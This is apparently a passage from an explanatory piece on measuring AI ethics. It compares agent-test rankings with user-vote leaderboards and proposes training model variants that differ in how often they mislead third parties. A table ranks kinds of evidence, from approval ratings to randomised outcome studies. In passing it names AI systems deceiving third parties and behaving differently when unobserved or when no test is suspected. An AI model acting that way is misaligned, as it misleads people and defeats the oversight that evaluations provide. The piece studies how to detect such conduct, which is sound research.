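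Comparing Gray Swan's ranking with a leaderboard of users' votes would face all these difficulties. The two also measure behaviour in different settings, since people usually vote on replies in a conversation, while Gray Swan tests agents doing tasks. A strong match would be interesting, but neither a strong nor a weak match would be enough to settle whether votes can be used as a measure of ethics.

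A more practical design would be to create 85 or more versions of one model that write in the same style but differ in how often they mislead third parties. This provides enough cases and removes the differences between companies. Because the researchers vary the conduct, they can also see whether it causes the ratings to change. The drawback is that the versions are artificial. In normally trained models, honesty towards users and honesty towards strangers may go together, and separating them deliberately would hide a connection that users could have relied on.

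### Ordering the evidence

The table ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest support for the claim that a system behaves ethically. This order applies when researchers have done each kind of study well. A large staged test with reliable detection is better evidence than a careless reading of a few logs.

| Type of evidence | What it can support | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
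| Approval ratings | Users liked the system, or felt that it respected them | It treats third parties well, or behaves well when users can't see |
| The model's statements about its own values | It can describe and endorse certain values | It applies those values to particular cases or acts on them |
| Tests of moral reasoning | It notices relevant details and gives sound reasons in the cases tested | It acts on its reasoning |
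| Checked reports of incidents | A certain kind of misconduct has happened | How often it happens, or that a system with no reports is safe |
| Staged tasks | It does or doesn't misbehave when tempted in these situations | It behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Representative records of real use | How often detectable misconduct occurs in practice | What happened to people afterwards |
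| Randomised comparisons of outcomes | Using the system makes certain people better or worse off | Which action caused the effect, or who was responsible |
| Staged tasks, records and outcomes that agree | It behaves well in the range of situations studied | It will behave well in new situations or after an update |
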